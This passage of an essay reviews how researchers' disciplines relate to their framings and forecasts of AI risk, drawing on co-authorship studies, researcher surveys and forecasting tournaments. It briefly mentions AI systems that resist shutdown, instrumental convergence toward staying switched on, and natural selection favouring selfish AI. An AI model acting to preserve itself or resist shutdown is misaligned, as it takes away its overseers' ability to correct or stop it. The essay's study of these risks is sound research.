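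Bengio's comparison of AI with invasive species is a plainer case of borrowing, since his degrees, according to CIFAR, are in electrical engineering and computer science. Boudry, whose *Curriculum vitae* shows a training in philosophy, borrowed his subject matter but kept his own field's way of working. His main complaint, that Hendrycks switches between two definitions of natural selection, is typical of philosophy.

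Even a complete list of authors could make borrowing from other fields look more common than it is, because computer scientists probably far outnumber biologists in this debate. Suppose 900 computer scientists and 20 evolutionary biologists write about AI risk. If all the biologists argue from evolution and only 5% of the computer scientists do, then 45 of the 65 people arguing from evolution are computer scientists.

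### Opposite conclusions from one frame

Hendrycks and Boudry both apply natural selection to AI systems but disagree about whether it will make those systems selfish. Researchers have also drawn different, though compatible, conclusions from economists' work on delegation. It led Hanson to doubt that smarter agents alone would bring disaster, and Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell to expect that rewards will routinely miss part of what people want. Even researchers trained in the same field can disagree about AI risk, as the computer scientists Bengio and Narayanan do.

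People who agree that the danger is great can also use evolutionary biology to support different remedies, so the fact that someone argues from it is a poor guide to what they want done. Hendrycks contrasts his view with one that blames unreliable training, which is roughly the view that Yudkowsky supports by citing human evolution. According to Hendrycks, people who hold that view think aligning an AI to a person is enough, whereas he thinks collective effects and malicious users matter too.

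### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured a different division, between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442.

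Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified each author the same way, based on that author's combined papers. They then drew a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined people on the same side. This is a substantial separation, since the figure would be about 50% if people in two groups of similar size paired up at random. But 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, meaning that their papers use terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which produce 83.1% overall if every collaboration joined two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. The calculation therefore seems either to have left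 out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the overall figure doesn't show how many authors were mixed.

Another of Roytburg and Miller's headline figures shows very little about safety and ethics in particular. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so a few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in this network.

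The distances between researchers are also hard to interpret. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

### How each field writes about the other

Researchers who never write together may still read and respond to each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for signs of this in 3,555 papers, 1,775 of them from the two main AI ethics conferences. The other 1,780 were safety papers, which came from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

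A language model read all but 19 of the papers in full. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low.

| Engagement | Combination | Label | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 95.4% |
| Low | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 papers |
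| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 papers |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 papers |

Confrontational papers were more than four times as common in ethics (1.48%) as in safety (0.34%), but they were rare in both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their measure is much broader. It would count a paper on helping image classifiers cope with noisy data as disengaged simply because its authors had no reason to bring up ethics. Nobody has made a similar count for any other pair of neighbouring fields, so it is unclear whether 95.4% is unusual.

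The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 of the papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately, scoring 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings where they found those reasons convincing, so the later agreement is not fully independent.

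The two fields overlap mainly on questions of values. About three in ten of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models robust to attack. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group discussed whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together, a question that arises in both the ecological and the organisational frames.

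### Why safety and ethics are not disciplines of training

These studies do not show whether researchers stay inside their home disciplines, because neither recorded which fields the authors had trained in. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by their vocabulary, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted them by where they appeared or who produced them. Such sorting would separate two computer scientists from the same department if one worked on biased hiring software and the other on AI systems that resist shutdown, and it would group an economist with a biologist if both wrote about losing control of AI.

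The choice of conferences makes the problem worse, because most of the twelve that Roytburg and Miller used are for computing researchers. They also left out journals and preprints, so their data could not include the biologists' article on evolvable AI in *PNAS* or Jones's working papers on growth.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that both fields draw on several disciplines in different proportions, and they list the effect of that mixture as an open question. They suggest that some of the hostility may come from these inherited differences rather than a clash of values. To find out, researchers could record the degrees of everyone who writes about AI risk and ask readers who don't know those degrees to identify the frame in each paper. They could then compare the rates at which biologists and computer scientists argue from evolution, so that the much larger number of computer scientists wouldn't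 skew the result.

### Which methods researchers accept

*Studying People to Study AI*, from August 2026, provides more direct evidence on how researchers judge one another's methods. It combines a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics with 17 interviews, and concerns research on human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Of the survey respondents, 32 chose technical work as their main area, 26 sociotechnical work, 25 governance and 10 normative work, which is mostly philosophical.

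They considered four possible harms: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hiring, and human extinction. For each harm, they rated the usefulness of several methods on a five-point scale. The methods included some that involved people, such as interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI, and some that did not, such as running computational tests for signs of misalignment.

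For biased decisions, a serious harm that is already happening, the statistical model implies that sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points more useful. For extinction, which is equally serious but lies in the future, the preferences shrink to about 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 among technical researchers. Technical researchers therefore see some advantage in methods involving people, but less than sociotechnical researchers do, and almost none for extinction.

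In the interviews, one technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained of an obsession with scale, and argued that researchers can learn a lot from careful work with ten people. But the criticism did not always divide by field. A technical researcher attacked colleagues for inventing a 0-to-100 scale and declaring it the measure of goodness, and a governance researcher called existing trials of how people use AI badly designed.

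Some of the reluctance to study people was unrelated to evidence. One researcher in a highly theoretical group avoided human studies because they feared colleagues would see them as "'woman' research". One participant said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of people using AI. Researchers in every area wanted to do more human research, and they named lack of time as the biggest obstacle. A field that publishes few human studies may therefore value them more than its output suggests.

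The survey has the same weakness as the studies of papers when used to measure disciplines, because participants reported the area they work in, not what they had studied. The governance category combined economists, lawyers and policy researchers, and 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one area. Most participants were also recruited from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the sample probably included few people with no interest in other fields' methods.

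Still, the survey suggests that researchers can borrow a frame from another field without borrowing the methods that field would use to test it. A computer scientist can compare AI to an invasive species in a paragraph, but collecting the kind of records that ecologists use to study invasions takes years. Hendrycks, for example, argued from natural selection without measuring how much faster selfish AI systems spread. But researchers can borrow the method too. Those who studied teams of Claude agents took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from psychology and tested it by experiment, as psychologists do.

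## Whether disciplinary background predicts risk estimates

A biologist and an economist could describe the danger of AI in different terms and still think it equally likely. Surveys can show whether risk estimates differ by field. Researchers from different fields disagreed a great deal about some older risks.

### Climate change and nuclear waste

The economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much global warming would reduce the world's output. In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he reported an enormous difference between disciplines, particularly between mainstream economists and natural scientists. Eighteen of the experts gave figures, which Roughgarden and Schneider later broke down by field in *Climate Change Policy* (1999). The table shows the average best guess in each group.

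| Field | Loss from 3°C of warming by 2090 | Loss from 6°C of warming by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mainly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The natural scientists therefore expected about nine or ten times as much damage as the mainstream economists did. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) say in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* that the scientists expected 30 times as much. They quote Nordhaus as saying that mainstream economists saw "about one-30th" of the potential for a calamity that the natural scientists estimated. He was probably comparing the chances of a calamity, because the averages don't fit a thirtyfold gap in expected damage.

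The gap is also based on very few people's answers. Nordhaus recruited three climate scientists, but one refused to give figures, writing, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates". Averaging two rows of the published data exactly reproduces the natural scientists' averages, so the group seems to have consisted of two people, who expected losses of 5% and 21% from 3°C of warming. By the same method, there were three environmental economists. Two gave estimates like those of mainstream economists (1.5% and 1.9%), and the third gave one more like a climate scientist's (16.3%).

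With so few people, the method of averaging matters a lot. In later work Nordhaus dropped the three highest and three lowest answers, which cuts the average loss from 3.6% to 1.8%. Roughgarden and Schneider point out that this removed every natural scientist. (Schneider was one of the three climate scientists whom Nordhaus had recruited, so he had a personal interest in the matter.)

The respondents may also have disagreed partly because they counted different things as losses. Those who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the goods and services that national accounts measure. One economist told Nordhaus, "I don't care about ants except for drugs", while another respondent worried that losing genetic variety could make tropical countries poorer.

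A discipline's views can also change. *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* reports a later survey of 738 economists who had published on climate in leading journals. They were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier, when concern was already significant. But all of them had chosen to study climate, so they are not a fair comparison with Nordhaus's mainstream economists.

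The evidence on nuclear waste is stronger because it comes from a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, reported in *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993). Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. These views seem to reflect a general outlook more than a judgement about nuclear waste, and people with that outlook may be more likely to choose the life sciences.

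Perceived risk also varied by employer, independently of field. Scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more nuclear risk than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private laboratories did.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that scientists' worldviews and values influence how they view risk, particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Nobody has observed a global catastrophe caused by AI, so anyone who gives a probability for one is working at those limits. One might therefore expect fields to differ at least as much over the risks of AI as over those of nuclear waste.

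### Four kinds of expert on AI progress

The largest comparison so far has found little difference between groups of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute set up *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) to survey the same experts every month. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. In the first three rounds, they forecast trends such as AI's share of drug discovery and the spread of self-driving taxis.

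The institute compared each pair of groups on every forecast that clearly measured AI progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold it used. The institute considered 32 close to that and concluded that the groups expected similar futures. This seems reasonable. Although 32 would be surprisingly many if the comparisons were independent, they aren't, because the same people answered many of the questions.

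A survey of this size could easily miss a small difference. With about 70 people in each group, a standard test would miss a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation roughly two times in three. (The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from their average.) But a gap that small would not explain much. If two equally large groups have the same spread of answers and their averages are *d* standard deviations apart, group membership accounts for

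*d*² / (*d*² + 4)

of all the variation. A gap of a quarter of a standard deviation accounts for 1.5% of it, and a gap of half a standard deviation for 6%. In Nordhaus's survey, by a similar calculation, field accounts for roughly half the variation, though two or three people are responsible for most of that.

Individual experts on the AI panel disagreed widely. One quarter thought AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. Knowing whether an expert was an economist or a computer scientist would have been little help in guessing which group they were in.

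This result has two important limits. The institute grouped people by the area they worked in, which may differ from what they studied, and it asked about progress and adoption. An economist and a computer scientist could agree on how soon AI will discover drugs but disagree on whether it will kill anyone.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI would cause one.

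| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's summary gives no results by field, so it does not show whether the agreement about progress extends to danger.

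The estimates do suggest how far a disagreement about speed could go. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and a computer scientist thinks it is 50% likely. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that progress can only be slow or rapid and that both accept the median expert's figures for 2100. The economist's overall probability of catastrophe is then

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%,

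and the computer scientist's is 6%. Even a large disagreement about speed would only about double the estimate. People who differ by a factor of 100 must also disagree about what very capable AI would do.

The experts' written reasons suggest one such disagreement between optimists and pessimists, over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Both groups agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

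Other surveys of AI risk add little on disciplines. Saeri and colleagues report the contributions of their 272 experts only in aggregate, so outsiders cannot sort the ratings by field. The survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers grouped people by area of work rather than discipline.

### Forecasts of the economy

Economists have a reputation for expecting gradual change from AI, because they think slow tasks will hold growth back. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested whether economists' forecasts differ from other people's. They surveyed five groups, including 69 academic economists and 52 AI specialists, about growth, employment and inequality in the United States.

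In every group, the median respondent expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, which is above the usual official forecasts of about 2% but far below explosive growth. The economists also took the technology seriously. On average, they gave a 61.4% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and even "moderate" meant that AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days.

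For the most informative question, respondents had to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots able to help in any home or factory. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5%, while experts as a whole expected about 4%.

Byrnes complains that economics makes people worse at thinking about advanced AI. Some economists replied that their colleagues merely expect less capable AI. But the economists in this study forecast modest growth even when told to assume very capable AI, which is evidence against that reply. The other experts' forecasts were only slightly higher, which suggests that economics courses are not to blame. All participants were also told that regulation and other obstacles might delay the use of AI, which may have lowered all the forecasts.

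Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also examined where the disagreement came from. A person's overall forecast combines a probability for each scenario with the growth they expect in it. With two scenarios,

overall growth = *p* × *g*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *g*₂,

where *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *g*₁ is growth if it happens and *g*₂ is growth if it does not. Two people can therefore disagree because they have different values of *p* or because they expect different growth in the same scenario. A variance decomposition estimates how much each source contributes.

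In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2.2% if it doesn't, for an overall forecast of about 2.6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises the forecast to 2.9%. If the forecaster instead keeps the chance at 20% but expects 10% growth with rapid progress, the forecast rises to 3.8%.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that most expert disagreement about long-run outcomes concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how quickly AI would improve. Economic effects are economists' own field, yet their forecasts diverged more when they had to assume rapid progress. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

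Economists and the public differed more over remedies than over forecasts. Of the economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and only 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported both the targeted and the broader measures. Training in economics may therefore influence policy preferences more than forecasts, although economists also differ from the public in income, education and politics.

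### Familiarity with AI safety

Even AI researchers differ in how much they know about the arguments for catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey that found two camps among 111 AI experts, also measured their familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

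Reading about AI safety may make experts more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it, and an expert who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some experts to read the arguments and seeing whether their estimates rise.

### AI specialists and superforecasters

The largest gaps in risk estimates have appeared between specialists and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, who explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and revised them over several months. Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the results for AI, where extinction includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

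| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists with the best reciprocal scores | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 1.82% | 0.088% |

The AI specialists' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Superforecasters are defined by their forecasting record, not by discipline, so this gap does not show that computer scientists worry more than, for example, biologists. It could reflect specialists' knowledge of AI, superforecasters' habits of reasoning, or who agreed to take part.

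The bottom two rows come from reciprocal scoring, an attempt to reward good forecasts of events that nobody can check for decades. Participants also predicted what the other participants would say, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. High scorers gave lower risk estimates than others in their own group. This might mean that careful thinkers find the danger less likely, but the top fifth included only five specialists. Superforecasters also did better than specialists only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, perhaps because they knew each other.

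A follow-up survey suggests that the gap arose partly because superforecasters expected dangerous AI to take longer. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour fully and cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and AI specialists put it at 6%, up from 2%. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%. The specialists' estimate for 2100 had been about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption, while their estimate for 2200 under it was just over twice as high. Only 23 specialists answered, and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

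The two groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction can still think too few people are working on it.

Which group looks more worried also depends on the size of the disaster. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

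### Whether arguing or keeping score settles it

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of argument did not materially move either side, despite incentives for participants to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on distant events, for which they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support of this, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

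Their explanation fits the specialists better than it fits the superforecasters, whose estimates also changed little. Participants have offered more mundane reasons. Some said they were tired by the time the two groups met, and others said comment threads were a poor place to discuss anything so complicated.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller project by the institute, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. The estimate from the concerned participants, all of them specialists, fell from 25% to 20%. The estimate from the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

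The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also did not expect events before 2030 to resolve much of the disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best test questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

Track records have not shown which group forecasts better either. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall.

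This weakens the case for trusting either group's estimate of extinction risk simply because of who made it, but it doesn't show that both estimates are equally good. People who make similar short-range forecasts can differ hugely about 2100, and a prediction about next year tests few of the assumptions behind a prediction of extinction. In a later account of the scoring, the institute says that questions resolving in 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

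### How recruitment creates and hides gaps

People who join a long tournament about human extinction are unlikely to be typical of their profession. The institute recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the tournament's 80 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may have been especially committed.

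Some of the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters may therefore reflect how worried participants already were about extinction. The 2026 panel offers a rough check, because it recruited more widely and used a similar definition of catastrophe. Even assuming rapid AI progress, its median expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave without that assumption. Those specialists finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The advances since then probably did not make AI experts less worried, so the difference in recruitment is a plausible explanation for the lower figure. However, the panel also included economists and policy specialists, who might have lowered its median.

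Recruitment can also hide a difference between disciplines. Suppose that 50% of computer scientists and 20% of economists expect AI to transform society soon, and that economists who expect this are four times as likely as other economists to study AI. Among economists who study AI, the share who expect a transformation will then be

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 50%,

the same as among computer scientists. A survey of economists who study AI would find no gap at all, even though the professions as a whole differed greatly.

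This is a serious concern for the studies that found agreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues recruited some economists because they had published on AI or spoken at conferences about it. They also invited faculty from the top 100 economics departments, which should reduce the problem, but economists uninterested in AI might still have declined. The monthly panel requires an even greater commitment, and economists who consider AI a passing fashion have little reason to spend years forecasting it.

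The surveys show that economists who engage with AI make much the same forecasts as computer scientists who do. They are weaker evidence about economists in general.

### How the wording changes the answer

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed the AI researchers whose estimates Jones used. They asked some researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, even though an outcome is always at least as likely as any one way of reaching it.

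Wording had an even bigger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be much closer. The respondents were all AI researchers, yet changing the question moved their answers by more than most gaps between professions. Grace and colleagues note that the researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

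The answer format affects estimates of tiny probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, which may partly explain the difference. The effect is probably smaller among people used to probabilities, but nobody has measured it among AI specialists. It would therefore be a mistake to compare economists who answered one survey with computer scientists who answered another.

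The people reporting a survey can also misread the question. The monthly panel's first report mistakenly gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% probability. The panellists had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. A panellist could be almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, so the figure was not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the difference.

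People from different fields may interpret the same question differently. An economist may read "$100 billion in damage" as lost output, while an ecologist may include damage to species that nobody buys or sells. Nordhaus's respondents seem to have differed in this way. Asking about deaths avoids some of the problem, but forecasters must still decide when AI counts as the cause. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so entangled with other threats that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

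### Fields that the surveys leave out

Among the disciplines whose frames appear most often in arguments about AI risk, only economics has its own group in these surveys. The monthly panel has no category for evolutionary biologists, ecologists or scholars of science and technology studies. Some of its computer scientists may work in security, but the institute does not report them separately. The tournament included 12 specialists in biological risks and 9 in climate, but the views of a specialist in engineered viruses are weak evidence of how an evolutionary biologist would see AI.

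The groups that do exist are often too small to estimate a median precisely. Only 29 AI specialists in the tournament estimated the probability of extinction by 2100. If they had been a random sample of their profession, the profession's true median could plausibly lie anywhere between their 9th and 21st lowest answers. For the five with the best reciprocal scores, the true median would have about a 6% chance of falling outside even the full range of their answers.

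A survey designed to compare disciplines would need about 250 people from each field to have a good chance of detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers should choose them at random from university departments, record what they studied as well as where they work, and ask everyone for the probability of the same harm by the same date. Many evolutionary biologists would then be estimating the likelihood of something they had hardly thought about. Surveying only those who had thought about it would bring back self-selection, so the researchers would have to run both surveys and compare the answers.
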